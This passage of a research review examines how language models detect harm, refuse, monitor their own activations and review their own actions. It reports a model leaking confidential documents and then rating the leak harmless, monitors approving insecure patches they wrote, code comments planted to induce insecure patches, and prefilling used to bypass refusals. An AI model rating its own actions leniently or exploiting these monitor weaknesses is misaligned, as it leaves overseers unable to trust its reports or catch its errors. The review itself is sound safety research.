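They relied instead on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. While the model processes the stated answer, such a head attends back to the result of the equation wherever the digits match. If the two numbers are 16 and 13, it attends strongly for the first digit but not for the second. If both are 16, it attends strongly for both digits, just as it would if both were 13, so its response to matching numbers doesn't depend on whether they are correct.

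To test the influence of six consistency heads, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the heads' attention patterns with patterns from a solution with only one error, at about three times the normal strength. The model then detected far more of the repeated errors. Because the patterns were amplified, this is better evidence that the heads can control the model's verdict than that they normally account for all of it.

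These heads are in layers 12 and 13 of the model's 28, and a probe can recover the correct sum only from higher layers. An attention head in layer 12 reads earlier tokens as they are when they enter that layer, so it can't use a sum that appears ten layers later. The architecture would allow a second check in the last few layers, but judging by their scores, the models rarely make one.

Bertolazzi and colleagues added the missing connection by taking the residual stream vector from layer 22, where the sum is available, and adding it at layer 1 on the next token. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and its accuracy on single errors did not fall much. Phi-3-mini also fits the explanation. It was the only model in which a probe could recover the sum reasonably well from the middle layers, and it caught the most repeated errors without this intervention.

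These were small models adding single digits, and larger ones may check differently. But the earlier discussion of joint training suggested that a monitor sharing the agent's layers benefits from the agent's representations, and this result limits that benefit to monitors that read the representations after they have formed.

### Refusal that disappears before the answer

In a reasoning model, a sign of danger in the request must still affect the answer after a long stretch of written reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a probe that estimates, at each token of this reasoning, how likely the model is to refuse. In several models with weak safeguards, the estimate rises, levels off about as high as in well-safeguarded models, and then drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. In models that refuse reliably, the estimate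 falls little or not at all.

To find the cause of the drop, the researchers applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at that point. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the probe's estimate. Removing about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Two of the weak models had given harmful answers to about 32% of direct harmful requests without any intervention.

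The paper treats the high estimate during reasoning as an intention to refuse, which is doubtful. In the probe's training data, the refused requests were harmful and the answered ones were ordinary chat, so a probe that tracked only harm would have separated them just as well. Because a model can detect harm without intending to refuse, the high estimate may mean only that the models continued to detect the harm while they reasoned.

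Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured the two signals separately. (MLP is another name for a feed-forward block.) They used probes for harm, and for refusal they calculated how strongly the residual stream $h$ favours words that begin a refusal, $R$, over words that begin compliance, $C$:

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

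Here $z_r(h)$ is the logit that word $r$ would get if the model stopped at $h$. The change in $E$ across a block measures how much the block pushes towards refusal. The researchers compared this change between harmful and harmless requests.

In six reasoning models from the Qwen family, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. The feed-forward blocks' push towards refusal stayed weak until the answer began, then jumped to a median of 16.8. So these models, at least, had little refusal to lose during the reasoning. The unsafe models may fail to form a refusal when the answer begins, rather than forming one earlier and abandoning it. The comparison with the unsafe models is indirect, because Qwen3's thinking models are among those that show little or no cliff. Removing the suppressing heads made the unsafe models safer, and this result holds under either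 interpretation.

### Badly set thresholds and unanswerable questions

Some gaps between detection and behaviour come from comparing different measures. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUROC is the chance that a hazardous case scores higher than a benign one, not the share of hazards flagged. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a model could rank every case correctly and still flag none.

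Suppose a model's logit for "yes" exceeds its logit for "no" by 3 on true statements and by 1 on false ones. It answers "yes" to every statement, so if half the statements are true, it is right half the time. Subtracting 2 from the logit for "yes" would make it right every time. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a similar model, which always answered "yes" even though the difference between its two logits ranked the cases fairly well. In such a model, the signal reaches the output, and a constant correction can make the answer depend on it.

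On a set of 3,369 questions, a probe at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B distinguished answerable from unanswerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, and on about 27% of the answerable ones. A badly set threshold doesn't explain this, because the unanswerable questions that the model answered had a slightly stronger probe signal, on average, than those on which it abstained. If the model abstained whenever the signal passed some threshold, the questions on which it abstained would have the stronger signal.

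It is less clear that the model should have used the signal. The answerable questions came from trivia and similar tests, and the unanswerable ones included predictions and matters of opinion. A model may reasonably abstain on an obscure trivia question or discuss a matter of opinion. The probe could also be detecting differences in style between the two sets of questions. Nobody changed the signal to see whether abstention changed with it. Models of this kind do seem to have a direction for abstaining, because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding a direction for knowledge-based refusals raised refusal rates, most strongly in a Llama model.

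A similar mismatch affects what agents do. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes can often detect from a model's activations whether it needs a software tool, but the model frequently fails to choose accordingly. How well the probes worked depended heavily on the task.

### Consequences for the four positions

A network can have a monitor without a restrainer, so an accurate probe is not evidence that the network oversees itself. Finding a detector for danger is therefore weak evidence, on its own, for separable restrainers. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for them, since their interventions changed judgement and refusal separately.

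Those who think restraint is spread through the network answer instead that the probe may capture only part of a larger representation, and the rest may govern behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers this objection to its own finding that models' actions in games lag behind their beliefs. It replies that if an accurate estimate is easy to read from the activations and the model doesn't fully use it, the model is failing to act on available information, however it represents the rest. This is a fair reply about performance, but it doesn't show which part of the network governs the action.

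Critics of jointly trained monitors worried that training would make the monitor less sensitive. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues adds a second way to fail. Training left the detector of harm almost intact but changed what the model did, so developers who checked only the detector would have found nothing wrong.

The same result gives some support to separate design. Zhao and colleagues used the surviving harm signal to classify incoming requests. In Qwen2, this classifier recognised 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model from Meta. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks that wrap a request in an elaborate template, recognising 53.5% compared with 91.4%.

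### How later training connects a signal to behaviour

A detector that has no effect on behaviour may still become part of a restraining component if training connects it to a response. Fine-tuning seems to have done this in Gemma by connecting its existing signal for unfamiliar names to a new response. If this happens generally, gaps between detection and behaviour show only that some connections are missing or weak.

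Weng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for this, from a comparison of 18 base models with their chat versions. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and later training did not consistently improve their accuracy. In all 18 pairs, the feed-forward blocks pushed more strongly towards refusal in the chat version, and the median share of the positive push supplied by the final quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Part of this increase is unsurprising, because chat training teaches models the standard opening words of a refusal and the measure counts such words. When the researchers changed the output of early attention blocks, the final refusal score shifted. The shift shrank substantially when they reset the later feed-forward blocks to their original outputs, so the early signal acts partly through those blocks.

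Researchers disagree about how much of the response exists before this training. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in the corresponding base model, and concluded that safety training repurposes it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared a direction computed from the base version of OLMo-3, an open model, with the chat version's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, which suggests that training created most of the refusal direction.

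Both findings could be true. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts in the base model differ on average by a vector of length 10, and this vector has a cosine of 0.155 with the later refusal direction. The groups then differ on average by 1.55 along the refusal direction. If individual prompts vary by only about 0.3 along it, that is enough to tell the groups apart, even though the two directions are nearly at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson finds that the chat model's activations vary very little along its refusal direction.

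Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can strengthen the connection between detecting harm and refusing. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports selecting 700 training examples in which the refusal estimate fell furthest between the reasoning and the answer. Fine-tuning on these lowered harmful answers to direct requests from about 32% to between 3% and 5% in two models. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that couples the directions for harm and refusal, which are closest in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late ones. A small amount of training may also undo the connection, since a few hundred examples made the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned accept harmful requests.

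Training may also connect only part of what a model can detect to restraint. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson patched increasingly large parts of the model's moral representation between matched requests. Larger patches had more effect on the model's moral judgements, but their effect on refusal stopped growing once they included a single direction for harm. Llama's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this varies between models. But a model like OLMo-3 may hold back from an act it would judge wrong only if it also represents the act as harmful.

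## Whether models monitor their own internal states

The detectors in the last section respond to something in the text, such as a harmful request, a political topic or two matching digits. A monitor like Minsky's B-brain would respond to the network's own activity. For instance, it could detect that an idea had become active before any sign of it appeared in the output. It is hard to test whether a language model has such a monitor, because its activations are normally determined by its text. A model that correctly describes its internal state may have inferred that state from the text.

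To test whether a model monitors its internal states, researchers change its activations and keep the text the same. If the model's answer changes to match, something in the network must carry information from the altered activations to the answer.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026) built a test on this idea in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey steered the model with the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer, trying different layers and strengths.

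A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to start talking about the concept, and can then notice that its output is strange. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injection.

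Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so guessing can't explain the successes, but a 20% success rate is too low to rely on. When Lindsey didn't explain the setup and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

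Lindsey proposes four criteria for calling a model's report about itself introspective:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
- Grounding: the report would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- Internality: the state influences the report inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network represents the fact that it is in this state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

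The last criterion is the hardest to meet. If a researcher injects a vector for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may answer "love" merely because the vector makes that word more likely. Telling whether a thought was injected requires a further step, since nothing in the vector represents having been injected. Lindsey regards correct answers about whether a thought was injected as indirect evidence that the model meets the criterion, and did not identify the underlying representation.

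A less interesting explanation is that injecting any vector makes a model more inclined to say "yes". Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no", and it didn't say "yes" more often. Other models may differ. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Victor Godet in which steering a Mistral model shifted its answer towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Godet later found that a model could still detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. A shift towards "yes" may therefore account for some results, and an experiment that only counts "yes" answers needs a control for it.

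### Features that hold a default "no"

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism that lets Gemma 3 27B detect injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials, with no false alarms. No single attention head seemed to matter, but detection fell to 24.2% when the researchers replaced the output of the feed-forward block in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection.

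The researchers looked inside these feed-forward blocks using transcoders, which approximate a block with a large set of more interpretable features. They took the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. Many of these gates are most active when nothing has been injected, and an injection weakens them. By default, they restrain the model from answering "yes", much as the features in Claude stop it from answering until it recognises a name.

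When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the weakened activity of an injected run without injecting anything, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no such effect, which counts against the idea that injection simply promotes "Yes".

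The strongest gate weakens whether a concept's vector is added or subtracted. A single feature can't respond like this to the size of an injection, because its activity only rises or only falls as its input increases. Two stages can do it. In a simplified version, let $x$ be the injection's size along some direction, positive or negative. Two features in an earlier layer each respond to one sign, and both suppress the gate:

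$$c_+ = \max(0, x), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -x)$$

$$\text{gate} = \max\left(0,\; b - w(c_+ + c_-)\right) = \max\left(0,\; b - w|x|\right)$$

With $b = 10$ and $w = 2$, the gate's activity is 10 without an injection, 2 at $x = 4$ or $x = -4$, and 0 when $x$ is above 5 or below $-5$.

Macar and colleagues call the earlier features evidence carriers. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of them, mostly soon after the point of injection. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to interjections or changes of topic. Removing the best few barely affected detection. Removing all the carriers that feed the strongest gate roughly doubled the gate's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. The monitoring is therefore spread over far more features than the restraint it controls.

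This arrangement is further evidence that the vectors don't simply push the model towards answering "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between their vectors and subtracting it each triggered a report. This could not happen if detection depended on a single direction.

The gates restrain only a claim about the network's state. The injected concept can still affect the answer while the model denies that anything is there. When "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

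### The effect of preference training

The base version of Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3% of trials) as when there was one, so it had no working detector. Its strongest gate showed the pattern above only weakly. Macar and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of later training produces the ability to detect injections. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, didn't produce it. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses.

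They then trained the supervised version further in several ways and subtracted its false-alarm rate from its detection rate.

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of responses | +14.4 points |
| DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 |
| Imitating the better responses | −13.5 |
| Imitating the worse responses | −16.2 |

A negative score means the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were some. Since imitating the better responses didn't help, the comparison within each pair seems to matter more than what the responses contain. Removing any one subject area from the data made little difference, and training on any one area alone helped at least a little.

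Nobody knows why this kind of training has this effect. Lindsey points out that the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, because models don't encounter injected concepts during training. The effect is modest in OLMo, whose official DPO version both reported the injection and named the concept in 3.5% of trials.

Refusal training seems to restrain these reports too. At a weaker injection strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections, with no false alarms. After the researchers removed its refusal direction, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. It both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. The researchers attribute this to refusal training, which they say also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. The gates still worked without the refusal direction, so the two restraints appear to be at least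 partly separate.

Macar and colleagues describe the increase in false alarms as modest, but how much it matters depends on how common injections are. If half of all trials contain one, about 90% of the altered model's alarms are correct. If one in 100 does, the altered model raises 0.64 correct alarms and 7.2 false ones per 100 trials, so only about 8% are correct. The unaltered model misses most injections, but its alarms are much more reliable.

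Detection can increase without more false alarms. The researchers also used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is permanently added to the model's activations. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false alarms. Gemma already had much of the necessary information but wasn't using it in its answers, like the models that recognised harmful requests and answered them anyway.

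### Whether something changed and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask the model to locate an injected concept instead of asking yes-or-no questions. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of these tokens or make no change, and the model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own output as a clue.

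Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters correctly identified the position of an injected concept in 44% to 66% of the trials that had one, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. In trials without an injected concept, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time. The researchers had picked the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the rates for concepts in general would be lower.

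Two groups of attention heads contribute to the answer. The gate heads are 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all heads. When Zou and colleagues copied the gate heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean one, the model began to report positions. When they copied clean outputs into an injected run, it answered "none" more often. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. They attend to the token just after the altered one, and redirecting their attention to another position usually changed the answer to match.

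The crossed intervention tests whether the gate heads and router heads do different jobs. The researchers start from a clean run and substitute the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at position 2 and the router heads' outputs from a run with the injection at position 7. The model should answer 7 if the gate heads affect only whether it reports a change, and 2 if they determine the position.

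| Model | Position from gate heads | Position from router heads | Each other position | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% | 39% |

(The figures for "none" are what remains after subtracting the total for the ten positions.) When the models named a position, they mostly named the one from the router heads. They named the gate heads' position little more often than the positions with no injection, and Llama named it slightly less often.

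In another experiment, the researchers gave the gate heads clean outputs while the router heads kept outputs from an injected run. The models mostly failed to report a position, although the router heads were supplying one. The two groups' roles partly overlap, since both affect how often a model reports anything.

The selected heads had larger effects than random groups of heads from the same layers, and they also worked with new concepts and new tokens, so their ranking is not the only evidence for them.

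These two studies use "gate" in opposite senses, since the gate features block a report and the gate heads can start one. The studies also examined different parts of the network. Macar and colleagues found that single heads made little difference, but Zou and colleagues tested heads in groups. Zou and colleagues did not study feed-forward blocks. The heads and the features might belong to one larger mechanism, or the two tasks might use separate mechanisms.

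It is also unclear how internal the altered state was. In Llama and Gemma, the injection worked best at the output of the first layer, where a token's vector is still close to the network's input. Later layers might process the injection much as they would a strange word. Zou and colleagues tested this by leaving the activations alone and replacing one listed word with the concept word. The models picked out the replaced position at most about 11% of the time, so an out-of-place word doesn't explain the result. An injected vector may still resemble an input that no ordinary word could produce.

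### Checking a word against an earlier intention

In these tests, the model has been told to look for a change. Lindsey also tested whether models consult their earlier internal states when nobody mentions injections. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply as the answer, a technique called prefilling. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident.

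Opus 4.1 could have concluded that it hadn't intended to say "bread" by rereading the conversation and seeing that the word didn't fit. To test this, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The text was unchanged, but the model accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting bread only after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect.

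The model's judgment therefore depends partly on what was active in the network before the word appeared. This is some of the best evidence that a network checks its output against an earlier internal state. Such a check could be useful because people prefill replies to get around refusals. The check was most sensitive to injection at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey suggests that the check may use attention heads that compare the word in the text with a stored representation of what the model was going to say. The heads that compare digits in worked sums work similarly but compare two pieces of text.

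### Recovering from steering

Some models recover when steering pulls them off the subject. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday topics while boosting an unrelated feature at every token. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and went on to explain probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

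Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. Four smaller models restarted and improved in fewer than 1% of answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude answers in which a model returned to the subject without comment.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for the cause of the restarts by comparing the network's activity on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions. They found 26 features that differed. Setting these features to zero cut restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were equally active didn't reduce restarts, and the 26 features also affected restarts on a new set of prompts. The features clearly contribute to restarts, but most restarts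 still happened without them. About half of the 26 were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, so they aren't simply detectors of off-topic text. The researchers don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

A restart could begin with a component that registers the disturbance in the activations, or with the model reading its own off-topic text. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used prefilling. They gave the same model, now without steering, the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as the start of its own reply, so that it had the off-topic text but not the disturbance.

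It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching runs with steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% with steering. The text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering seems to hinder both restarting and correcting. An internal signal might still contribute in the steered model, but the restarts aren't evidence of one.

After the restart, the model often stays on topic even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. One possible reason is that recent on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. To measure this effect, the researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's text in three conditions, using 447 cases of recovery.

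| Text before the part that was scored | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about 22 of the 46 points gained after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest: the wording of a correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, restarting may activate other components, or the model may use the disturbance itself as a sign of what to suppress. Only the last two would involve anything like an internal monitor.

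Selection could also account for some of the remaining 24 points. The paper's definition of steering resistance requires a later attempt to score higher than the first. If the researchers chose the 447 cases this way, they partly selected the text after a restart for scoring well, but not the text in the other two conditions.

Training can teach a model to restart more often without making its corrections better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented answers that start off-topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly, training it only on the correction. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic also raised restarts, from 7.4% to 31.7%, while the success rate per restart hardly changed. The fine-tuning experiment tried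 only one recipe, without steering during training, so another might do better.

This resistance could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken steering that developers add for safety, and the model cannot distinguish between the two.

### Unusual states and unusual text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this yet establishes introspection in the strong sense. For that, they require a report to use information about the network's states that isn't available from the input, which they call privileged access. The report must also come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain size could detect interventions reliably without representing anything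 about the system's own states.

Some earlier experiments fail even the first condition. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that small classifiers trained only on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model. The task therefore did not require the model to have access to its own activations, though it had seemed to. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences in a related version of the task, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

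Another kind of evidence comes from models that predict their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting the fifth word of their answer before writing it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. This suggests that a model has access to information that other models lack, but it may not have a monitor. It can predict its answer by starting the same computation that would produce it, without any part of the network observing another part.

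Concept injection meets the first condition because it gives a model information that the text doesn't contain. But it is unclear what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when someone had altered them, so a detector of unusual activations in general would score just as well as a detector of tampering.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial, often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the text, the models couldn't distinguish it from injection. Llama tended to report an injection in every kind of trial, and Qwen tended to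 report nothing. Gemma 3 27B, in which Macar and colleagues found the gates, also failed this test.

Zou and colleagues have evidence against the broadest version of this explanation. They injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, and their three models reported a change no more often than without an injection. A detector of any large deviation would have responded. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers had selected the concepts for being easy to locate but hadn't selected the random vectors. Lindsey, however, found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials when they were about four times as strong as the usual injection. A general detector could also respond only along directions that the network uses, and Lindsey considers something like this plausible.

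The prompts about obsession put the network in an unusual state, even though the cause is in the text. A component that responded to that state would still be reading the network's activity, so a model's failure to identify the cause doesn't prove that it lacks a monitor. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that correctly identifying the cause wouldn't prove that it has one. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal anomaly as introspective if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Some of the dispute is about definitions. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition of metacognition for language models.

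The evidence carriers and gates in Gemma plausibly count as a monitor in the sense defined at the start, at least for injected concepts. Singh and colleagues require more than this for introspection. Such a monitor would also be of limited use for oversight, because if it can't distinguish tampering from an odd prompt, it would raise false alarms whenever a user wrote something strange. Nobody has shown that the same components respond to problems that arise without an experimenter's intervention, such as a plan to deceive.

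### States that a model can't put into words

Most of these tests can find a monitor only if its signal reaches the model's answer. *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), addresses this limit. Zou and colleagues cite it for characterising which internal representations a model can put into words. In psychology, a global workspace is a shared store of information that many mental processes can draw on. If reportable representations form something like this in a language model, as Gurnee and colleagues claim in their title, then a component could monitor another part of the model and influence it directly without its signal entering the workspace, and asking the model would not reveal that component.

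A model may not report an internal signal even when it could. Macar and colleagues describe a study in which Theia Pearson-Vogel and others tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model's middle layers contained signs that it had detected an injection, but in its written answers it almost always denied this. When the researchers added accurate information to the prompt about how introspection might work in such a model, its rate of reporting injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

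## How monitors trained with the agent compare with monitors trained apart

Developers already have models check themselves, though the models usually review their outputs rather than their activations. For example, a coding agent writes a patch and then reviews it, or an assistant proposes an action and then rates its risk. The monitor and the agent then share all their weights, so training one also trains the other. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model rates an action more leniently when it has just taken that action itself.

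### Leniency towards a model's own actions

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed how the rating model encountered it. They compared three formats:

- Baseline: the user presents the action in a new conversation.
- Previous turn: the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and the rating in a single reply.

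They also varied who had produced the action. A rating is on-policy if the model produced the action itself, and off-policy if another model or a person did.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In another task, comments planted in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch, and the researchers asked it how risky the patch was or whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks included 200 scenarios, half of them scam emails, and a simulation in which an office assistant could leak confidential documents.

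In the baseline format, a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one 99% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the previous turn and to 89% when it appeared in the same turn. A stricter threshold can't fully fix this, because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones.

In one security setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as the monitor's own. In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

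Telling a model in a new conversation who had written the patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

When another model had written the patches, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones 99% of the time in every format. The paper's text and figure differ on which model gave these ratings. According to the figure, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If so, the two cases differed in which model did the rating, as well as in whether it had written the patches. A broader comparison, in which models rated one another's patches, avoids this problem and shows the same pattern, with most of the inflation occurring when a model rated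 its own patches.

The pattern has exceptions. Ratings also shifted in the 200 computer-use scenarios, although none of the models had produced the actions being rated. When essays the models had not written were presented as their own, three of the ten models became more lenient on average and seven became harsher.

Developers often test a monitor off-policy, on a fixed set of examples. Khullar and colleagues point out that such a test can overestimate how well the monitor will work on the agent's own actions, and lead developers to choose the wrong alarm threshold.

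The baseline monitor also shares all its weights with the agent, and it did well, so the harm in these experiments came more from the shared conversation than from the shared weights. Developers can avoid most of it by copying the action into a new conversation. This takes more compute, because the new conversation can't reuse the computation the agent has already done. How much the bias matters in long agentic tasks is less clear, since the tasks in the study were short and models seldom took seriously harmful actions on their own.

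### The cost of shared blind spots

A new conversation doesn't help with errors that the model fails to recognise whoever made them. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its tasks. A monitor that misses 20% of the errors lets through

$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 2% of all tasks. If the monitor shares the agent's faults and therefore misses 60% of the errors, 6% of tasks contain an error that nobody catches, which is three times as many.

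To see how large the overlap has to be, let $s$ be the share of the agent's errors that fall in a blind spot common to both, and let $m_0$ be the monitor's miss rate on the rest. If the monitor misses everything in the blind spot, its overall miss rate is

$$m = s + (1 - s)\,m_0$$

With $m_0$ at 20%, the miss rate reaches 60% when half of the agent's errors are in the shared blind spot.

But a monitor that shares the agent's layers may also have better information. If this lowers its miss rate outside the blind spot to 5%, it does better than a fully independent monitor that misses 20%, provided that the blind spot covers less than about 16% of the agent's errors. Above that, the independent monitor does better. A developer can find out which monitor is better for a particular agent only by testing both on that agent's errors, because the monitor that misses 60% of them might appear to miss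 only 20% when tested on another agent's.

A probe on a frozen agent has some of both advantages, because it reads the agent's activations but can be trained on labels from elsewhere. Two companies published detailed accounts of such probes in January 2026.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's earlier system used separate language models to check users' requests and the guarded model's answers. Their training data came from a "constitution", a written set of rules about allowed content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

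Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as Claude produces each token, and gives the exchange a score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the text of the exchange. Anthropic made this classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
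3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The combined score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, whereas the probe has to judge the exchange while it is still in progress. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to be suspicious of harmless openings that sometimes lead to harm. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight each position $t$ by how harmful the averaged score $\bar{z}_t$ makes it look:

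$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

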